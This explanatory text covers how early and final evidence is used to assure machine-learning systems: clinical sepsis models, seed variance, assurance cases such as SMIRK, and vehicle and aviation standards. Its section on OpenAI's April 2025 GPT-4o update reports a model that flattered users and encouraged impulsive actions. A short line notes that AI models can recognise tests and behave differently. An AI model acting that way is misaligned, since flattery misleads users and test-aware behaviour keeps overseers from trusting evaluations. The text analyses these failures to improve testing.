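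In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered relevant tests or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's existing suspicion could raise a patient's score. Its developers had also defined the start of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. The model predicted what its developers had trained it to predict, but a hospital needs a warning before its staff notice the problem.

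Earlier predictions are also based on less data, which could explain part of the drop. But a later version of the model's AUC fell by at most about 0.03 under a similar restriction, so a drop this large is not inevitable.

Developers can guard against this by counting only predictions made early enough to be useful, using only information available at that time. To do this, they need the hospital to have accurate times for every order and test result. They would also need to ask doctors how late a warning could come and still help, which they can do before training anything.

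### Averages that conceal a weak group

A model can do well on average but badly for a particular group of people. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes patient groups that software found by searching a model's results. In one group, largely men with a high body mass index, the model was right 89 per cent of the time but detected only 10 per cent of the patients who had the condition.

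Both figures can be true because most of the group were healthy. The model correctly cleared 95 per cent of healthy patients. Together, the figures imply that about 7 per cent of the group had the condition. Out of 1,000 such patients, about 71 would be ill, and the model would find seven of them. It would also clear about 882 of the 929 healthy patients, for a total of 889 correct answers. A program that declared everyone healthy would give more correct answers, 929. The 10 per cent detection rate is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, but even a rate of about 20 per cent would be poor.

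The usual precaution is to report results by age and sex, but a breakdown by sex would mix these patients with all other men and could easily miss the problem. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) compares these standard breakdowns with automatic searches for unlabelled groups. It also averages the search results over several random starting points to make them more stable.

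Chance can also mislead a search of this kind. If software examines 40 groups, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of looking weak by accident, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. The team therefore needs data from new patients to confirm that a group is weak, and collecting it can be expensive. If the group makes up 2 per cent of patients and 7 per cent of its members are ill, the team would need data on about 36,000 patients to find 50 ill members. Recruiting patients directly from the group may be cheaper.

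### Models that score alike but behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data but differ in ways that testing on that data cannot detect. The developers then get one of these models more or less at random.

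In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the model's initial values. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would typically be about half a point apart on the ordinary photographs and about 11 points apart on the pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

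D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Ten copies of the model differed more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A clinic with that type of camera could not tell from the standard test whether it had received one of the better copies.

The problem also occurs in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) made six adapted copies of a speech-recognition model, training each on the same 460 hours of recordings and again changing only the seed. On held-out recordings similar to the training data, the copies' error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points. On another collection of recordings they differed by 8.57 points, and the copy with the lowest error rate on the first test had the highest on the second.

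The gaps between groups of speakers also varied. The model made the most errors on Black speakers, and its error rate for them varied by 4.68 points across the six copies. The conventional margin of error for a single copy was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for the choice of test recordings but not for random variation in training. Increasing the training data to 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the effect of the seed on most measures but did not remove it.

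Retraining a model can invalidate an earlier test result even when the code and data stay the same. The main countermeasure is to stress-test the exact copy that will be released, using conditions in which trained copies are likely to behave differently, such as a new camera or heavy rain. An early hazard analysis can suggest those conditions.

Developers can also train several copies to see how much they vary, but the number needed depends on the measure. Ginjala and colleagues estimate that detecting a moderate difference between two designs takes five trainings of each for one measure of ethnic disparity, but 94 for a measure of disparity between accents. They think no one will train that many. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, in medical imaging, variation between random seeds raises the evidence needed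 to claim that one model is better than another.

Training several copies of a network and keeping the best one can be another case of selection by luck, even when the evidence consists of formal proofs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks by how often a verifier could prove that small changes to an image would not alter their answers. For networks that read handwritten digits, the copies with the most proofs on one test set also tended to have the most on another, but for networks that recognise frost on Mars, the correlation between test sets was as low as 31 per cent.

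### A test unlike the real setting

Early tests tend to happen wherever data is easiest to get. This matters for the sepsis model because its performance depends heavily on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. A good result at a hospital with healthier patients would therefore be poor evidence that it would work at a cancer centre.

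Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. Epic's own tests at three sites had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures broadly matched the later results.

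The alert threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases still varied a great deal between hospitals. It was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another. If the first site had used the second site's threshold, it would have missed many more patients with sepsis. At the thresholds that caught 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the hospital.

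The 60 per cent figure excludes some sepsis cases. The model is unreliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30 per cent of the sepsis cases. Catching 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent means catching about 42 per cent of all cases.

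A model can also look better when its results are counted per patient rather than per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many researchers evaluate such models per patient, for instance by using each patient's highest score, whereas a nurse sees each score as it arrives. At Emory Healthcare, one of the four systems in Wong and colleagues' study, 25 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis, but only 4 per cent of the high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. The per-patient figure is useful for deciding whom to put on a watch list, but it would mislead a hospital that wanted to know how often to send a nurse urgently to a patient.

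Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. Collecting data took Michigan four months for 1,345 sepsis cases and MetroHealth, in Cleveland, about a year for 1,850. Ideally, both versions of the model would have run silently while doctors worked without alerts, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. Live alerts can change when doctors order antibiotics and tests, which affects which patients the study counts as having sepsis. General-purpose AI models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

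### Changes after the check

A check also loses value when what it covered changes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version had become too eager to please, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

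The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

Small effects can add up to a problem that separate tests miss. Suppose a test can only detect rises of at least five percentage points in the share of flattering answers, and each of four changes adds two points. Each change passes the test, but together they add eight points. Changes can also interact, and ten changes form 45 pairs, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Developers can instead test the final combination and, if it has a problem, retrain the model with one change left out at a time. With ten changes, this takes up to ten more training runs.

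OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and the results of its standard tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The A/B test was probably also a poor safeguard against it, because it counted the same kind of approval that the new training signal rewarded. If people tend to approve of flattery, a model that learns to flatter will do well on both the training signal and the A/B test.

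The only warning came from the least formal check, in which experienced OpenAI staff talk to each new model before release. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable measurements instead and released the update, finishing the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

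OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These measures will delay some good updates. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to say how much weight their impressions deserve. It can start collecting that figure by recording their opinions before each release.

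OpenAI could withdraw its update quickly because it ran the model on its own servers and still had the old version. A carmaker may need much longer to reach every car, so it has more reason to repeat its checks after a change.

### Treating a provisional result as settled

Some early results mislead because people forget how provisional they were. Epic developed its first sepsis model with data from three healthcare organisations. According to Wong and colleagues, hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations were using the second version of Epic's model and more than 100 were still using the first. Some may have had good reasons to keep the first version, such as the work of switching or a patient population for which it does reasonably well. But a hospital that has never tested the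 model locally cannot know how well it works for its own patients.

People can pass on a result without the conditions under which it was measured. An engineer may know that an AUC of 0.83 came from billing records at a few hospitals, but a manager who reads the figure in a sales document may not. Once the manager has defended the purchase, they also become less open to contrary evidence.

Teams can guard against this by writing the limits next to the result. For the stop-sign detector, the note might read: "Model 14 was the best of 20 on internal test data, which contained only daytime photographs. The result is good enough to justify a month of recording on roads. We have no evidence about rain or darkness, and the result does not apply after retraining." Writing the note takes a few minutes. Enforcing it is harder, because someone may have to refuse to use the result for an excluded purpose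 when the project is behind schedule. That person needs the authority to refuse.

Even a flawed early check can be useful with such a note attached. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish scientific claims, which can depend on small differences in performance, from engineering decisions, for which a rough estimate is often enough. Fregonara and colleagues' results support this for choosing between models, since the same model came first on all five tasks whichever way they tuned the models. A team could therefore reuse its test data to choose a model but require fresh data before claiming that the model meets a safety requirement.

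Early screening also saves money. In the opening example, suppose a detailed check costs 100 times as much as a screen. Checking all 1,000 components in detail would cost as much as 100,000 screens. Screening them all first and checking only the 840 that pass would cost as much as 85,000, a saving of 15 per cent. The company would also find 120 serious defects while they were still cheap to fix. But it would have to re-examine or lose the 40 sound components that the screen flagged, and it would still need the detailed check to find the 80 defective ones that passed.

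## How does an assurance case use early and detailed evidence?

By the time a machine-learning component is ready for release, its makers may have hazard tables, data checks, test scores, a few proofs and many hours of recordings. In an assurance case, they arrange this material into an argument that others can examine. They state what they claim, which evidence supports each part of the claim, and why that evidence is enough. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

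### A small safety case

Suppose a carmaker wants to release a function that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. A minimal safety case could have one top claim and three sub-claims.

| Claim | Evidence | When the team gathers it |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the braking function is acceptably safe | The three sub-claims below | Throughout |
| The team searched systematically for hazards | Records of two hazard reviews | Before training |
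| The car fails to brake for fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 | 2,995 independent encounters without a failure | On the fixed version |
| The car brakes needlessly less than once in 100,000 miles | About 300,000 miles of silent testing without a false command | On the fixed version |

The top claim also needs a context that defines what the claim covers. Here, the claim covers version 14 of the model, in daylight, at up to 70 kilometres an hour. "Acceptably safe" means that every hazard on the team's list is within its limit. Without this context, nobody could say whether a crash at night counts against the claim.

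Engineers often draw an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of shapes and arrows. In GSN, a claim is a "goal" and a piece of evidence is a "solution". Other shapes mark context, assumptions and the strategy for splitting a claim into smaller ones. In most safety cases, the evidence makes a claim more probable but does not prove it, so defeaters are still possible.

Suppose a reviewer notices that every pedestrian in the 2,995 encounters was an adult. Hawkins would call this an undercutting challenge, because it removes the reason to think that the measured rate applies to children, without showing that the car fails to brake for them. A rebutting challenge would be direct evidence against the claim, such as a test in which the car failed to brake for three out of ten child-sized dummies. The carmaker can't restrict the function to roads without children, so the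 team has to run more tests.

### What the hazard review supports

The early hazard reviews support the first sub-claim but not the other two. Suppose two suppliers later train models for this function, and one model misses 1 in 10 pedestrians while the other misses 1 in 10,000. The review records would be identical for both models because the reviews took place before either existed.

The wording of the first sub-claim also matters, because the records can show who took part, which methods they used and which hazards they listed, but not that the list is complete. Hawkins's worked example is an insulin pump with three hazards in its log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The argument covers each in turn, and it would look just as complete if the analysts had overlooked a fourth, such as electric shock.

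The top claim therefore depends on an extra step, from "the team searched for hazards" to "the team found the ones that matter". The carmaker should record this step as an assumption, so that later tests and incidents can be used as evidence against it. Hawkins would also move the first sub-claim into a separate "confidence argument", because it describes the team's process rather than the car. Mixing the two kinds of argument tends to produce a long document in which readers lose track of how the makers control each risk.

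### AMLAS, a ready-made outline

Engineers can build the argument for a machine-learning component from existing patterns. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a six-stage method. At the end of each stage, the team fills in an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks for the component, its requirements and the evidence.

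| Stage | What the team argues | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements given to it | The five later stages |
| 2. Requirements | The machine-learning requirements capture the original ones | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Data checks |
| 4. Learning | The development was sound, and the model passes on internal test data | Development log and internal test results |
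| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data new to the developers | Independent tests, and proofs where possible |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets them in the real system | Integration tests and monitoring |

The claim in the fourth stage is only that the model passes on the internal test data, so a favourable early result can stay in the assurance case without being used to support a broader claim. The broader claim comes in the fifth stage and needs its own evidence.

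AMLAS also calls for the most independence in the fifth stage. As in the stop-sign example, people outside the development team supply the verification data. The pattern includes an explicit claim that verification was independent, which the company has to support.

The argument assumes from the first stage that the system's safety engineers gave the component the right requirements. AMLAS leaves the evidence for this assumption to the whole system's safety case. A stop-sign detector could therefore pass all six stages with a distance requirement too short for the car's top speed.

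### SMIRK, a complete published case

The stop-sign detector is AMLAS's own worked example, but *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) labels its fog results as illustrative. In Sweden, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) tested the method more fully in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They built a pedestrian-braking system called SMIRK and published its code, data and safety case. They believe theirs is the first complete application of AMLAS by people who did not design it.

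SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. When a collision is less than 4 seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector compares that part of the image with the training data and can block the braking if the two differ too much. This protects against braking for harmless objects.

Borg and colleagues claim only that the component meets its safety requirements on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They ran all the tests in a simulator and warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The assurance case for this narrow claim still needed all 34 items that AMLAS lists, such as data sets, logs and test reports.

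The early checks shaped the requirements. A hazard workshop identified two hazards, missed pedestrians and needless braking. A formal inspection of the requirements document then led to an added requirement that the component recognise pedestrians of any size and appearance. Engineers who had not worked on the model led the verification, using simulated figures that the developers had kept out of training: a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

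| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test report | 0.13% | 2.3% |

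The network alone produced too many false detections, but the anomaly detector brought them within the limit. The verification team concluded that the component met every requirement.

That conclusion is doubtful. In the last row, the result of 2.3 per cent meets the limit in the test report but not the one in the requirement. One of the limits may be a mistake, but whether the result passes depends on which one is right.

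The anomaly detector also caused errors that the averages don't show. It removed 307 false detections within 80 metres, but it rejected 2,762 correctly detected pedestrians, all less than 50 metres away. The construction worker was the pedestrian in 2,546 of these images, or 92 per cent. Each figure went through the same scenarios, so the worker should appear in about 29,000 of the close-range images. That makes the miss rate for the worker about 9 per cent, above the limit of 7. Borg and colleagues treated children as the most difficult group and showed that the component met its main limits for them, but they report no such check for the worker. The anomaly detector was trained on three adults in casual or office clothes, so it may have rejected the worker because of the different clothing.

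Once SMIRK rejects an object in a single image, it continues to reject that object. The tests of the whole system were too few to show how often this would stop the car from braking. SMIRK braked in all 25 planned scenarios with a pedestrian, but only four of these involved the worker. A system that missed 9 per cent of workers would pass four such tests about 69 per cent of the time.

In two of the 25 scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit her at 15.99 metres per second. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the start, it would have hit her at about 6 metres per second. The network detected her as soon as the radar reported a collision course, so the delay was probably elsewhere, perhaps in the radar report. Both collisions counted as passes because the test only required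 SMIRK to start braking.

Some of the limits also have a weak basis. Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed that it was workable for SMIRK, but they did not derive it from an acceptable rate of harm. They acknowledge that their simulated roads contained almost nothing that could be mistaken for a pedestrian. The evidence on needless braking therefore covers a few geometric shapes, but no animals, road signs or shadows.

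### Preliminary, interim and operational versions

Long engineering projects commonly issue a safety case in three versions: a preliminary version after the requirements stage, an interim version after the design and first tests, and an operational version just before the system enters service.

In the preliminary case for the country-road function, only the sub-claim about hazards would have evidence, and the other two would have test plans. The preliminary case is still useful because, before the team has recorded 2,995 adults, a reviewer could point out that the plan includes no children. The interim case might add results from internal test data, which would justify paying for the full tests but not releasing the car. The operational case would need results from the version for sale.

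A later change reopens some claims and leaves others standing.

| Change | Search for hazards | Failure to brake | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | Stands if the function is the same | Reopens | Reopens |
| The team finds training images among the recorded encounters | Stands | Reopens | Stands if its recordings are separate |
| The carmaker wants to allow city driving | Reopens | Reopens | Reopens |

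People usually track these effects by hand. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes automating part of this work. Engineers label each claim that still lacks evidence and link important assumptions to monitors in the running system. If a monitor detects a violation, the software marks the claim "Reopened" and attaches the log. After an update, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use earlier cost estimates to decide which evidence to renew first.

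The example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. So far only the design stage has been built, in which a tool rewrites parts of the argument when the results of a mathematical analysis change. This saves clerical work and keeps outdated results out of the case, but people still have to judge whether the new results are good enough.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also suggest giving each claim a confidence score and reopening the claim when its score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. This idea has less support, because NASA (2016) examined proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and found little evidence that they give trustworthy results in practice. Most proponents had offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. A measurable trigger for reopening a claim, such as a camera that stops sending images, is easier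 to trust.

Monitoring can also lead developers to search for hazards again. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system in clinical use for diagnosing prostate cancer, whose developers had followed AMLAS. The system could correctly identify a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The original analysis had missed this hazard, so the team had to revise it. The team could still truthfully claim to have searched for hazards, but not to have found them all.

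Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. The application's owner then can't freeze the version that the evidence describes. A contract that requires notice of each update would help the owner learn of changes, as would running a fixed set of tests every day.

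### Patterns for newer systems

AMLAS deals mainly with models that learn from labelled examples. Some experimental driving systems also take instructions in ordinary language, which creates new hazards. A passenger might tell the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) offers two argument patterns. In one, engineers argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and in the other, that it accepts safe ones. The second is needed because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. The engineers split each argument by situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing.

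Patterns save effort and remind teams of claims they might forget, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. Yu and colleagues applied their patterns to SimLingo, a system that drives in a simulator, so it is unclear how well the patterns would suit a real car. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very few reports of reuse even for older patterns, particularly between organisations, mainly because few people publish their experiences.

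### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, whose publications include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. In Hawkins's summary of her objections, people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and neglect the rest. If they begin after the design is finished, the case can't improve the design, and they are under pressure to reach a favourable conclusion. They may also come to see the document as the goal.

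Suppose the car fails to brake in one of the 2,995 encounters, and the log for that test has a half-second gap. An engineer assembling the safety case might blame faulty recording equipment and leave the test out. If asked to show that the car is dangerous, the same engineer would start with that test. The engineer could be honest in both cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

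The usual example of what can go wrong is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, finished about 18 months before the accident. It had taken nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

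*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers". Those involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weak evidence about rare accidents, because even 30 years without one would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the fleet averaged fewer than about one every ten years.

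The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. But Haddon-Cave's inquiry also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. Haddon-Cave was criticizing how people carried out the work, and the conclusion implies that a good safety case can save lives. It doesn't answer Leveson's concern that the format itself encourages bad safety cases.

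### Do independent review and defeaters help?

One reply to Leveson is that someone independent should review the case. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which shared responsibility for the failure, according to the extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. In SMIRK, a separate verification team accepted the 3 per cent limit although the written requirement allowed only 1 per cent. Independence is more useful when reviewers start from the original requirements and get credit for finding faults.

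Leveson has also suggested that safety cases lead regulators to think like the people who present the evidence. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't then suffer badly from the same bias. This is a fair challenge to the idea that safety cases are uniquely vulnerable, but aviation's good record could have other causes, such as detailed rules and decades of accident investigation.

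Hawkins responds by building the search for defeaters into the writing of the assurance case. After adding each level of claims, the writers look for reasons to doubt it before they continue. They assess the top claim rather than assume it is true. This directly addresses the problem of starting too late and gives reviewers a written list of doubts to check. It is less certain to reduce bias, because writers who want a favourable result can choose doubts that are easy to answer. As with hazard lists, a reviewer can guard against this by writing a separate list first.

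There is little evidence on whether any of this leads to better decisions. Habli and colleagues, who work at the University of York, where much of the research on safety cases began, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. The main review they found relied on published papers and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. They add that most other safety activities have the same problem, and that it is more useful to compare safety cases with other ways a company could spend the money, such as following detailed technical rules for its industry.

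An experiment could test whether the safety-case format helps reviewers find flaws. Researchers could give one group of engineers a safety case with a planted flaw, give another group the same evidence as ordinary reports, and count how many in each group find the flaw. They would need nearly 100 engineers in each group to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 40 to 60 per cent in the share who find it. The experiment would not show whether writing a safety case leads designers to build a safer car.

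## How do safety standards treat the early and the final stages?

Companies rarely decide alone which evidence to put into an assurance case. Standards bodies publish recommended methods, and in many industries a regulator must approve a product before anyone can sell it. Regulations are law, but published standards record what a committee of experts agreed on, and a company can usually ignore them unless a regulator or customer insists. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, also publish technical specifications and reports on subjects where practice is still unsettled. Drafts are not binding, although engineers often follow them for years before they are final.

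Most binding rules for cars, aircraft and medical devices were not written with machine learning in mind, and most documents that address it directly are voluntary or unfinished.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Before engineers design the system, they carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment. They rate each hazardous event for severity (up to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the event would be dangerous (up to 4), and for how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm (up to 3). If no rating is zero, the sum determines the safety integrity level. A total of 10 gives D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

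Suppose an emergency braking function might brake fully on a motorway for no reason. Analysts could give this event the top rating on all three scales, which makes it level D. If the design limits each braking command to a short pulse, the driver behind has a better chance of reacting. The third rating might then fall to 2, and the level to C. This early design decision would change how much evidence the company needs years later.

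Before release, engineers verify the hardware and software, validate the safety goals in a real vehicle and complete a safety case. An assessor then judges whether the work achieved functional safety. At level D, the assessor can work for the same company but must be independent of the department that developed the product, including its management and release authority.

ISO 26262 lists many methods in tables that grade how strongly the committee recommends each one at each level. A company can use a different method if it explains why. Some of the methods, such as code coverage, lose their meaning for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage.

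The standard also sets numerical targets, but only for random hardware failures. At level D, the target is fewer than one dangerous failure of this kind per 100 million hours. A burnt-out camera chip counts towards that limit, but a trained model's failure to recognise a cyclist in heavy spray doesn't, because no hardware has broken.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with cases like the cyclist, in which a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. Early on, engineers look for weaknesses in the specification and for conditions that could trigger them, such as spray or low sun. Later they test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones, for example by driving long distances on varied roads. Before release they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and afterwards they watch for new triggers. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criterion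 and must justify it.

ISO published PAS 8800 in December 2024 to extend both standards to AI components. It covers safety requirements for the component, the data, and the argument that ties the evidence together, as in the stop-sign example. A publicly available specification (PAS) is provisional and can last at most six years, so ISO will have to convert PAS 8800 into a more permanent document or withdraw it by the end of 2030.

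UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL, is for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its first edition appeared in 2020 and its third in 2023. The company developing the vehicle writes a safety case, and an independent assessor checks it against long lists of topics it should cover. The company has to propose and defend its own measures of safety, because UL 4600 doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

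All four documents are voluntary in themselves. In Europe, a government authority approves each type of vehicle against binding regulations, including UN rules such as Regulation No. 185, which includes virtual, track and road tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it later finds a safety defect.

### Aviation's three safety assessments

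Aircraft safety assessment, which long predates machine learning, begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list the ways each function could fail and classify the effects by severity. For large aeroplanes, the limit is about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, one hazardous failure per ten million, and one major failure per 100,000. The classification also sets a development assurance level, from A for catastrophic failures to D for minor ones, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the system.

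The preliminary system safety assessment comes next. Engineers examine a proposed design, look for combinations of faults that could cause the failures on their list, and write requirements for each part. Once the system is built, they carry out the final system safety assessment, using test results and analyses to show that the system meets those requirements. The industry standards ARP4754B and ARP4761A, both revised in 2023, describe this sequence. The regulator, such as the FAA in the United States or EASA in the European Union, decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

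A camera system might recognise a runway and show the pilots whether they are on the correct approach path. If analysts rate a wrong display as hazardous, the system needs level B. In aviation, engineers can often assign a lower level to one part of a system if an independent part would catch its errors. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA doesn't allow this reduction for learned components and will initially accept them only at levels C and D, so the project would have to stop or change at its first assessment. The company might restrict the display to clear weather, when the pilots can see the runway themselves and would notice an error. If the analysts then rate a wrong display as only major, the component needs level C.

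A learned component also complicates the final assessment. Engineers usually estimate failure rates for hardware, but for software they rely instead on the rigour of the development process. A trained model is software with a measurable error rate, so EASA wants the company to update the safety assessment with the model's final test performance.

### EASA's W-shaped process

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean developed a process for building learned components in a joint project in 2020. EASA describes it as an adaptation of the V-model. It joins two Vs into a W. The first V covers the learning process, and in the second, engineers put the finished model into the aircraft's software and hardware. EASA's *Concept Paper: Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, whose second issue appeared in March 2024, sets out the steps.

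In the planning stage, the company describes how it will meet each of EASA's objectives, from requirements to the final checks, and how this work fits with conventional development.

Engineers write the component's requirements and define its operating domain more precisely than that of the whole aircraft. For example, the aircraft might be able to land when visibility is 1 kilometre, while its runway detector is meant for 3 kilometres or more. The detector would then need a way to identify when it is outside its domain. The engineers also write requirements for the data, such as the resolution of the images and the accuracy of the labels. Specialists check that the domain's limits agree with the component's functions. This check is validation in the engineering sense, and it happens before any training.

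Later steps often produce new requirements. For example, if blur from vibration causes the model to make errors, the camera needs a steadier mounting. EASA requires the company to pass such requirements back to the people assessing the safety of the whole system, since a change made to improve the model's performance may create a hazard elsewhere.

**Data management.** The company collects, labels and prepares the data, then divides it into training, "validation" and test sets. EASA uses "validation" in the machine-learning sense, so this set is internal test data. For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the other two, though EASA may accept some overlap for less critical uses. Even without shared data points, frames of one landing could end up in different sets, like frames of the same road sign. It would be safer to assign each landing, or better still each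 airport, to a single set.

Before training, EASA requires the company to choose the type of model and write down the acceptable level for each performance measure. EASA does not set these levels, because they depend on how the model will be used. It also requires a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the model could perform in use than it did in development.

One classical bound depends on the number of training examples, n, and on d, the "VC dimension", which measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With probability 1 − δ,

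gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

With a VC dimension of one million, which is small for a modern network, the company would need about 124 billion training images to guarantee a gap below one percentage point. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for large models, and it allows an alternative that uses a large separate test set and doesn't depend on the model's complexity. By a standard formula, about 15,000 independent test images would limit the gap to one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. In practice, a good statistical test therefore replaces the theoretical guarantee, provided the test images resemble those in use.

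In the training stage, developers train models and compare them on the internal test data until one performs well enough. They record the results and any later changes to the model, such as storing its numbers with less precision so that it runs on a smaller computer. They also have to show that the training process is reproducible.

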